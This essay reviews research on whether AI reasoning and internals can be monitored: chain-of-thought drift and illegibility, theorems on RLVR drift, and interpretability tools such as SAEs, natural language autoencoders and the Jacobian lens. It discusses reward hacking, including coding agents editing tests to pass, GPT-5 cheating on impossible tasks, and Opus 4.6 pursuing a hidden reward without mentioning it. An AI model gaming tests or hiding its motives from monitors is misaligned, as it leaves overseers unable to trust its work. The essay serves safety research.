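The strangest examples come from OpenAI's models. The same discussion quotes o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and reports that "overshadow" appeared in o3's reasoning up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. GPT-5's reasoning included fragments such as "Ear illusions" during an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models.

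People disagree about whether rewarding answers caused this drift. One commenter says that no other company's models, even more capable ones, write anything as strange as o3 does. Another, who worked on research into o3's transcripts, replies that the extreme repetition appeared only after safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the chain of thought directly. Before that, o3 already used some words with new meanings. If this is right, the new meanings are better evidence about the effects of rewarding answers than the repetition is. Comparing companies can't resolve the disagreement, because outsiders seldom know which companies trained their models to reason readably.

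### Whether models use text that people can't read

Odd text in a model's reasoning matters more if the model uses it. In 2025 Arun Jose reported that three open models, DeepSeek R1, R1-Zero and QwQ-32B, often reasoned illegibly about difficult science questions. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, which describes the study and an attempt to reproduce it, reports that QwQ answered less accurately when Jose cut off its reasoning where it started to become illegible.

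Sullivan and Koller conclude that the illegible text is useful to the model and therefore legible to it. The conclusion is too strong for two reasons. Cutting off the reasoning at that point also removes any readable text that came later, which might have been what helped. Text can also be useful without having a meaning, because extra tokens give the network room for computation that doesn't depend on their meaning. The result shows that QwQ benefited from something after the cut. A better test of meaning would replace only the illegible passages with unrelated words of the same length.

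It is also unclear how often the illegible text occurs. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that rerunning Jose's code on R1 produced no garbled passages. The most illegible new example was a long, confused but readable attempt at a chemistry problem. The language model that graded legibility also gave worse scores to coherent text that switched languages, so a bad score didn't always mean the text was unreadable.

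The problem may have been that the company hosting R1 for the original experiment ran the model badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the test with a different host, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, with no text scoring above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish. Jose found the criticism convincing and accepted that the original paper didn't support some of its claims, but still thought it had some evidence that models use illegible reasoning. He pointed out that odd text could help a model even if readable text would help it more.

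In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers deliberately produced gibberish by training small models on math problems with much more random token sampling than usual. In several runs, the reasoning filled with stray code and words from many languages while accuracy held steady or rose. The steps needed for the answer still appeared in plain language between the bits of gibberish, which the models seemed to have learned to ignore. The researchers also tried to get a useful private code by rewarding short reasoning. With a target of 50 tokens, a model mostly stopped doing useful work and guessed. In another run with a looser target, the reasoning stayed generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

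### A mathematical measure of drift

Sullivan and Koller define drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let P be the distribution of human writing and π the model's distribution:

D(P ‖ π) = sum over all texts of P(text) × ln(P(text) ÷ π(text))

For each text, the formula compares how likely people are to write it with how likely the model is to write it. If people write a text 20% of the time and the model writes it 10% of the time, that text adds 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14 nats, to the total. The total is zero if the two distributions match, and infinite if the model never writes something that people sometimes write.

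Language drift is the average of this divergence over the questions x that people ask:

LD(π) = E over x of D(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))

Here E is the expected value, z is the chain of thought, and y is the answer. The definition covers the reasoning and the answer together.

The measure depends mainly on how little probability the model gives to text people would write, and much less on how strange the rest of its output is. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do on half its runs and produces gibberish on the other half. It gives every human text about half the probability that text has in human writing, so its drift is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

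### What training permits

The first theorem concerns RLVR. Sullivan and Koller treat a training run as a series of versions π₀, …, πₙ in which the expected reward never falls. They prove that, across all such runs from a given starting model, drift has no upper limit:

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

"Sup" stands for the least upper bound. The proof uses, for each question, the reasoning that people would be least likely to write. It then constructs a series of versions of the model that put more and more probability on that reasoning followed by the correct answer. The reward never falls, because the answers keep getting better. The probability of all other reasoning approaches zero, so the drift grows without limit.

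The same proof would work if the model settled on a single sentence of plain English, because it would still leave out everything else people write. Drift can therefore be infinite even when the text is legible. But the path in the proof leads to the oddest text available, so the theorem does show that rewarding answers doesn't rule out illegible reasoning.

The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce worked examples, including their reasoning. Here each version must fit the examples at least as well as the one before. Drift then has a finite limit γ, which depends on the examples and the starting model:

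sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ < ∞

Drift is limited because the examples are a fixed distance from human language, and the model can't get worse at matching them. The limit could still be high if the examples were strange, and a particular SFT run could drift further than a particular RLVR run.

The theorems describe what is possible, and Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR doesn't cause drift by itself. Because reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, they propose that drift appears when a task is new to the model and training has to discover behaviour the model didn't already have, which brings new ways of writing with it.

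### Training the same models in two ways

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with SFT, for 30 runs in all.

The researchers measured the drift indirectly, by testing how well other models could follow the reasoning, because calculating it directly would require the full distribution of human writing, which nobody has. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three outside models read the partial reasoning without the question and guessed which answer it was leading to. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

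In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. The table gives the results for the best version from each run. A negative gap means the RLVR text was harder to follow than the SFT text.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Gap, outside readers | Gap, sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
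| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The accuracy before training counts an answer as correct even if the model then invented another question. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve them. Only these two models produced RLVR text that was harder to follow, as Sullivan and Koller had predicted. The pattern held when they compared versions with similar accuracy.

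This is modest support for their hypothesis. Only one of the three models, Qwen, already knew the task, and it differs from the others in other ways too. The tests also compare RLVR with SFT rather than with the untrained model. SFT trained the models to imitate written solutions, so part of the gap could come from SFT making the text more ordinary.

The drift was also mild. In one run, Llama had to work out how many jewels a girl has if she has two fewer than a boy with 25, and it wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The subtraction is backwards, but a person can see what it means.

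Sullivan and Koller conclude from the second test that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma developed its own way of writing. If so, a monitor that had learned to read one run's text might struggle with another's, even if both runs started from the same model and used the same data. But the test doesn't show whether a run could read its own text better than the other runs could, which would be more direct evidence of a separate language. The text might have been harder for every model to read, including the one that wrote it. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, by contrast, several odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in many independent runs. That training was much more random, so both results can be true, but they suggest that drift is partly shared between runs.

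### Whether readable reasoning costs accuracy

The third theorem has the most serious implication. It says that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward. If R(π) is the model's expected reward, then for every ε ≥ 0 there is some δ > ε such that

max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ ε

A model earns the highest possible reward only if it gives the best answer every time. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift. Any finite limit on drift therefore rules out such a model, and a looser limit lets a model get closer to it. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't make chains of thought easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks.

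The difficulty is that LD covers both the reasoning and the answer. The standard formula for splitting a KL divergence separates them:

total drift = drift in the reasoning + average drift in the answers, given the reasoning

The second part can grow on its own. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and people choose each half the time after writing the same reasoning. A model keeps that reasoning word for word but chooses A, the correct answer, 90% of the time. Its drift is

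0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

If the model's accuracy improves to 99%, the drift rises to about 1.61 nats. As accuracy approaches 100%, drift approaches infinity, even though the reasoning hasn't changed. The theorem's assumptions allow such a model. Limiting only the drift in the reasoning would therefore not reduce reward in this example, and the theorem doesn't show that it would in other cases.

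Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection and reply that changing the answers while keeping the reasoning is still language drift, because it changes what the reasoning means. When people usually get a problem wrong, most human reasoning about it leads to a wrong answer. A model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer would no longer mean by that reasoning what people mean.

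This reply works for some cases. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B" and the model then answers A, a monitor that relies on the text will be misled. But reasoning can also leave the answer open, or people can reason well and slip at the last step. A model that slips less often hasn't changed what the words mean. A model could also learn to write nearly every time the kind of correct solution to a hard problem that people write only sometimes. A person could still read every line, but the model would have drifted a long way by this measure.

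The measure can even rank models in the wrong order for monitoring. The model that writes ordinary human reasoning and then answers correctly 99% of the time has more than twice the drift of the one that writes gibberish on half its runs. The theorem is valid, but it mostly shows that very accurate models differ statistically from people. It doesn't support the claim about monitorability, which would require a measure that tracks readability and evidence that real networks need unreadable text to perform well. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally, and acknowledge that they don't know how much drift a given gain in reward requires in practice.

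They do point to DeepSeek's experience as evidence of a trade-off between readability and performance. After seeing R1-Zero mix languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. That result, from early 2025, shows the effect of only one rule, which also penalised mixed-language reasoning that a bilingual person could have followed.

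More recent evidence covers a wider range of models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weaker models unfinished reasoning from stronger ones and measured how much it helped them complete the task. Across 85,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the reasoning from the highest-performing models and from the most efficient ones helped least. Strong models may skip steps that weaker ones need while still using words with their ordinary meanings. The result still matters for monitoring, because on math and logic problems, how much the reasoning helped weaker models predicted how well a weak monitor could check it.

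## Why a model's internal activity resists a short summary

When the written reasoning is incomplete or hard to follow, people can look at the model's activations instead. A developer can record every activation and weight, but having these numbers isn't enough to understand the model, because nobody decided what they should stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

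### More concepts than neurons

The simplest way to summarize a model's internal activity is to note what activates each neuron. Researchers who did this in older language networks found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern of activity across many of them.

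Imagine that three neurons in the coding agent have to represent four concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tests | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bugs | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Passwords | −1 | −1 | 1 |

When the agent reads a test that contains a date, the patterns for dates and tests add up to (2, 0, 0). No single neuron shows what the agent is reading about, because neurons 2 and 3 are at zero even though both concepts use them, and neuron 1 responds to both. The three neurons together do show it. If multiplying the activations by a concept's pattern and adding up the results gives a positive total, the concept is present. The total is 2 for tests and −2 for bugs.

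This works for any one, two or three of the concepts. If all four are present, the patterns cancel out to (0, 0, 0), which is also the result when none are present. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are active at a time. Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, which leaves room for a great many patterns that barely overlap. But these networks don't come with a table of the patterns, so researchers have to find them themselves.

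### Probes

A linear probe finds the pattern for one concept. Researchers collect activations from texts that they have labelled as containing the concept or not, and train a simple classifier on them:

probability that the concept is present = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w gives each neuron a weight, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In the example above, a probe for tests would learn weights close to (1, −1, −1).

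Probes take little compute, but each one tests only for a single property that a researcher thought to look for. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing research between 2016 and 2019 that found many kinds of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. Finding the information doesn't show that the network uses it, which is also true of the classifier that Baherwani and colleagues trained on filler tokens.

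### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the whole table without labels. It is a small separate network, trained on a very large number of the model's activations. For each list of activations x, it chooses strengths f₁, …, fₘ for the patterns d₁, …, dₘ in a dictionary that it learns along the way. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ. Leaving aside some technical details, training minimises

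‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ), with every fᵢ ≥ 0

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term is necessary because a dictionary with more patterns than neurons can usually rebuild the same activations in many ways. In the example, (2, 0, 0) is one part dates plus one part tests, but it is also 1.5 parts dates, 1.5 parts tests, half a part bugs and half a part passwords. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first.

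Researchers then name each dictionary entry, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most. By mid-2024 they could do this for models with billions of weights.

The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favors a brief description, which may not match the units the network computes with. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so two SAEs can produce different sets of concepts for the same model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) as one of several signs that interpretability findings don't carry over well to new data. Barez and colleagues list other common faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and broad concepts that split into several narrow ones.

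Imperfect dictionaries are mainly useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, because a probe is often just as good when researchers know which concept they want. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary probes and found that the features gave no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results on practical tasks that year and gave SAE research a lower priority.

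### Tracing a single answer

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Circuit tracing addresses this with an attribution graph for a particular prompt. Each node in the graph is a feature, and each arrow is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to a later one or to the output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses such a graph to examine an odd case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model processed the problem, and it outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The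 model had apparently worked out the answer before calling the tool.

This explains one answer well and suggests that the model may disregard a tool whenever it already has a result. But it doesn't show how often this happens, and it doesn't cover problems the model can't solve without the tool. The graph also depends on the dictionary that supplies its features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short introduction to the research, Anthropic concedes that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves" because their outputs are still complex. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field more broadly for relying mostly on case studies, which are hard to compare or generalise.

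### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a description of them. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for making the difference small:

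average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score directly measures how much a readable summary loses. Even several paragraphs about a single token leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially. Translating them into French or shuffling their points had little effect, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than in a private code.

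The descriptions have helped researchers find faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a hidden instruction that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often, so the descriptions had captured something that affected its choice.

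The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. A description's general theme is more reliable than its details, and a claim that recurs over neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the passage, which they could check against the text, because there is no such check for claims about what the model is thinking.

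Much of the score may also come from describing the prompt. Before the main training, the researchers trained both networks on summaries of the text up to each token, and this alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Someone who had read the prompt could have written those summaries without looking inside the model.

### A small set of unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates which words a set of activations tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they compute

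J = average of ∂(activations in the final layer) ÷ ∂(activations in this layer)

J is a table of how much a small change to each activation in a layer changes each activation in the final layer, averaged over many positions in a thousand texts. Because it is an average, J reflects what activations generally do rather than how the model uses them in one prompt. Multiplying the layer's activations by J, then converting the result into token scores the way the model does at its last layer, produces a ranked list of words.

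For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

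Only about 25 of these word patterns are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but they have most of the effect on this kind of reasoning. The researchers used a separate method to find the pattern for an unspoken step, then split it into a part made of word patterns and a much larger remainder. Swapping the word-pattern part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers blocked the remainder from acting through the word patterns.

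Gurnee and colleagues call this set of patterns a global workspace, after a theory of how people become aware of information, but take no position on whether models have experiences. Their experiments used Anthropic's models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a summary, because a list of 25 words is short enough to read. They also show that variance is a poor guide to what matters, since a description could miss most of the variance and still contain the steps that determine an answer.

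But much of the model's behaviour doesn't go through the workspace. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the workspace's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When the researchers suppressed the strongest word patterns, the model's accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to near zero, but its scores on multiple-choice exams hardly changed.

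The workspace might therefore reveal a coding agent's plan to edit a test if the agent had to reason its way to that plan, but not if the edit was a well-practised habit. There is some evidence that it can reveal bad intentions. In a model that other researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens's list included "secretly" and "trick". However, the lens mostly misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and its lists are largely unreadable in the first third of the layers. A listed word also gives only a topic, so a reader still has to guess what the model will do about it.

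### Whether internal explanations predict new behaviour

Researchers judge most of these methods by intervening on the activations and seeing what happens. Anyone relying on a model also needs to know whether the explanation still holds for inputs that nobody has tried.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of five tasks. In one task, the model decides whether an item's price lies within a given range. According to earlier research, it compares the price with each end of the range and then combines the two results. The unfamiliar versions of this task used lira signs instead of dollar signs, or contained typos. Neither change affects the right answer, but the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%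 with lira signs and to 80% with typos.

The researchers' best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still follows the known procedure on a new prompt. They take the activations that hold the result of a comparison on that prompt and insert them into runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the outputs change as the procedure implies, the model probably followed it on the new prompt too, and its answer is probably right.

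The table compares this with two simpler methods on the price task. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Lira signs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first words | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

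The probe was best on familiar prompts but did little better than guessing when the currency sign changed. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and its average score across all ten was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

This is good evidence that an internal explanation can remain useful on new inputs. But the method predicts only whether an answer is right, not what the model will do, and it needs a procedure that somebody has already worked out. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 0.79 on familiar prompts, slightly below the 0.81 for the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions about law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format. An agent's decision whether to edit a test is probably more like MMLU than the price task.

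Li and colleagues asked whether they could predict which rule a model would follow on a new kind of input. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. In training, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also properly nested, so a model could reach a perfect score by counting or by checking the nesting. The researchers then tried strings such as "())(", where the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong. All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings but disagreed about these.

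The researchers tried to predict which rule a model would follow by looking at its attention heads, the components that determine which tokens each position draws on. In some models, a head singled out the places where more parentheses had closed than opened, which is the information needed to check nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that did this on familiar strings went on to reject most badly nested strings. Of the models that rejected most badly nested strings, 68% had such a head.

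The fairest test used models that had played no part in setting up the prediction. Predictions from the head scored 0.85, on the same scale as before. Predictions from just the number of layers and two other training settings scored higher, at 0.95, because those settings strongly affect which rule a model learns. But when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of layer count and weight decay (a setting that pushes unneeded weights towards zero), the settings were almost useless, at 0.54, while the head still scored 0.73. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turn statements into questions, a similar head scored 0.76.

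Most surprisingly, when Li and colleagues disabled the models' attention patterns, models with the most common kind of head followed the nesting rule more closely. That kind of head was a reliable sign that a model followed the rule, even though it made the model follow the rule less closely.

This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who conclude that only the features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The studies' different designs may explain the conflict. Li and colleagues compared many models, where a side effect of learning a rule can identify the models that learned it. Huang and colleagues compared prompts within one model, where a new prompt can remove the side effect without changing the rule, or vice versa. A company with a single large model is closer to the second situation, because it can't train hundreds of variants to learn what a particular head usually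 indicates.

### Compact structure or many special rules

Researchers disagree about how much a better method could achieve. Some think networks contain compact structure that patient work can uncover. Barez and colleagues trace this view to the "Circuits" research programme of 2020, which treated networks as understandable features connected by understandable algorithms. The main argument for it is that a model can handle endless inputs it has never seen, so it must have general procedures, which are much shorter to describe than all the cases they cover.

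The opposing view is that a network is a large collection of special-purpose rules, each useful for a narrow range of inputs. Training keeps whatever improves the model's predictions, and billions of weights have room for many narrow rules. Enough of them would look like a general ability on most tests. A short summary would have to leave out most of the rules, and the missing ones would matter most on unusual inputs, where people need the summary.

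The parentheses experiment provides evidence for both views. The models' judgements clustered around a few rules instead of spreading out evenly, which supports the first view. But on the new strings, 18 of the one-layer models used a third rule, accepting any string that began with an opening parenthesis. None of them used it on familiar strings, where it would have failed. Li and colleagues think that the rule was left over from early training and that later training suppressed it only where it caused errors. Even a perfect summary of these models' behaviour on familiar strings would have left out this third rule.

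How compact a model is may also depend on how it was trained. All 18 of those models were trained without weight decay, and none of the one-layer models trained with weight decay used the leftover rule.

The workspace experiments also gave mixed results. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected if several computations use the same representation. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most of the failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the workspace before the swap. The model may handle those concepts in some other way, or the lens may not capture them well.

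Disabling a mechanism may not show how much a model relies on it. Flattening attention in the parentheses models reduced their accuracy by only 0.6% on familiar strings but had large effects on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered.

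Comparing summaries of different lengths would distinguish the two views better. Researchers could write one-page, ten-page and hundred-page accounts of a model, then measure how well each helps a reader predict the model's behaviour on kinds of input the researchers never saw. If the model's structure is compact, accuracy should rise quickly with length and then level off near the limit set by randomness in the model's outputs. If the model is a collection of special rules, each extra page should help with only a few more cases.

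Predicting failures in advance would also be strong evidence for compact structure, because a list of rules that fit past behaviour would seldom allow it. Li and colleagues mention an earlier 2026 study by Gurnee and others of how a model tracks line length. The researchers inspected the model's attention patterns, worked out how the count could go wrong, and then built a "visual illusion" that made it go wrong in that way.

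The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* tests something similar on olympiad mathematics. Entrants must use a model's internals to predict whether it will solve variants of a problem it has already solved, with details changed. In the organisers' first trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points) and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing.

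## How behaviour changes from one context to another

A model that solves a problem and then fails a version with different details is inconsistent, but it may still be predictable. Someone who is polite at work and rude at home is also inconsistent, yet a friend who knows this can predict how they will behave from where they are. Their behaviour depends on context in a lawful way, meaning that a short rule connects the two, and a summary of their behaviour can be predictive if it includes that rule. If they were polite in some meetings and rude in others, and nobody could find a rule shorter than a list of the meetings, the dependence would be lawless and no summary would be predictive.

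It can be hard to tell which kind a model shows. On impossible coding tasks, stricter prompts seem to reduce GPT-5's cheating, but one prompt that forbade changes to the tests hardly helped, so this rule is rough at best. Researchers have to test such a rule on contexts they didn't use to find it. The rule also has to rely on things people can observe before the model acts.

### Why training ties behaviour to context

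The behavioural selection model, from which Betley takes his definition of a cognitive pattern, attributes changes in behaviour between contexts to the different patterns that those contexts activate. In this model, training makes each pattern more or less influential depending on the results it produces.

Suppose the coding agent starts training with two patterns, one that edits the test and one that repairs the bug. It edits the test in 30 of 100 runs and passes every time. It tries to repair the bug in the other 70 and passes half the time. A simple form of reinforcement learning then trains the agent to imitate its passing runs, so the share of runs with an edit becomes

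new share = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the old share, a is the pass rate for editing and b is the pass rate for repairing. Of the 65 passing runs, 30 contain an edit, so the share rises from 30% to 46%. Two more rounds raise it to 63% and then 77%, although nobody intended to teach the agent to edit tests.

Suppose that some training tasks have locked test files. Trying to edit the tests never leads to a pass in those tasks, so *a* is zero and training removes the habit in that context. If the network can tell the two situations apart, the agent will end up editing the test file when it is open and repairing the bug when it is locked. This behaviour follows a rule, and a summary of it needs only one condition, which is whether the test file is locked.

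Behaviour in new contexts is hard to predict because training did not shape it there. If every open test file in training was also in a folder called "tests", the editing pattern might depend on the file being open, on the folder's name or on both. All three versions earn the same reward, and their behaviour differs only when the agent meets an open test file in another folder. Similarly, the parentheses models gave the same answers on familiar strings but followed different rules on new ones.

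Betley counts a vocabulary as better if it helps people understand, predict and align models. By that standard, "the agent has a test-editing pattern that open files activate" is better than "the agent is dishonest", because it identifies where the behaviour should appear and what might stop it.

But a vocabulary of patterns can describe any behaviour, lawful or not. Whenever the agent does something unexpected, an observer can add another pattern with its own trigger, until the description is as long as the record of what the agent did. Selection also acts on results, so it doesn't separate patterns that produce the same ones. Even someone who knew everything about the rewards would have to test the agent in new contexts or look at its activations to find out which version of the editing pattern it had learned.

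Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers want measurements because the discussion has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, and because knowing which pressure produces a bad trait would let developers change that pressure. The framework tracks how often traits appear, so it could explain why test editing became more common in training without identifying the computation behind it.

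### Changes in wording

Many studies have found that even a change of wording, one of the smallest changes in context, affects models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models contradicted themselves when the framing of a problem changed, acted against their stated beliefs, or gave probabilities that broke the rules of probability. They point out that people do all of this too. Because someone can have a fairly stable opinion and still express it inconsistently, Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions.

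Researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked 16 separate questions, three about how likely the event was and 13 requiring a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

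Twelve of the decisions formed matched sets. In one question, the model had to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another gave no threshold, but missing a case counted as four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. The second question has the same threshold, because the expected harm of not screening is 4p and that of screening is 1 − p. A model that maximised the average result would therefore treat all three questions alike.

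Smolin and Wilder assume that the hidden belief z, a number between 0 and 1, affects each decision as follows:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z ÷ (1 − z)), with β > 0

P is the probability that the model answers yes. Each question has its own α and β, which together set the threshold, the belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. The larger β is, the more sharply the answers change around the threshold. With a threshold of 20% and β = 2, a model with a belief of 10% answers yes about 16% of the time, and one with a belief of 30% answers yes about 75% of the time.

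This is a demanding test of lawfulness, because one number per case must account for all 16 answers. After fitting the equations on some cases, the researchers took new cases, estimated z from the three answers about likelihood, and predicted the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood. For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of answers in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made almost no difference.

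The stronger evidence comes from testing the rule in contexts it wasn't fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted a shared version on two of the three framings and tested it on the third, then did the same with the three fields, and finally tested it on a new framing and a new field together. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in them. In these tests, they estimated the belief from other decisions. Estimating it from the answers about likelihood gave similar results, except that the predictions explained less of the variation when the new field was Werewolf.

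Wording did affect the weaker models, which often required a higher probability before accepting a bet than before making the equivalent decision in another form. This difference can still follow a regular pattern. If a model's answers rise and fall with the same belief in both forms, we can describe the model as more cautious about bets. Smolin and Wilder note that this caution could reflect an aversion to risk. The effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested for this effect.

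An observer may need fewer than 16 questions. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers combined. Once the researchers accounted for the estimated belief, a capable model's decisions carried little further information about the truth, so the models didn't seem to be acting on much knowledge that the estimate left out.

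The study excluded cases in which a model's answers didn't follow the required format. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but fewer than 1% of any field's cases for the two GPT-5.6 models, so the weaker models may be even less orderly than their scores indicate. The tasks are also narrow, since each requires a single decision about a yes-or-no fact. An agent deciding whether to edit a test may already know that the function has a bug, in which case the important question is how it acts on that knowledge.

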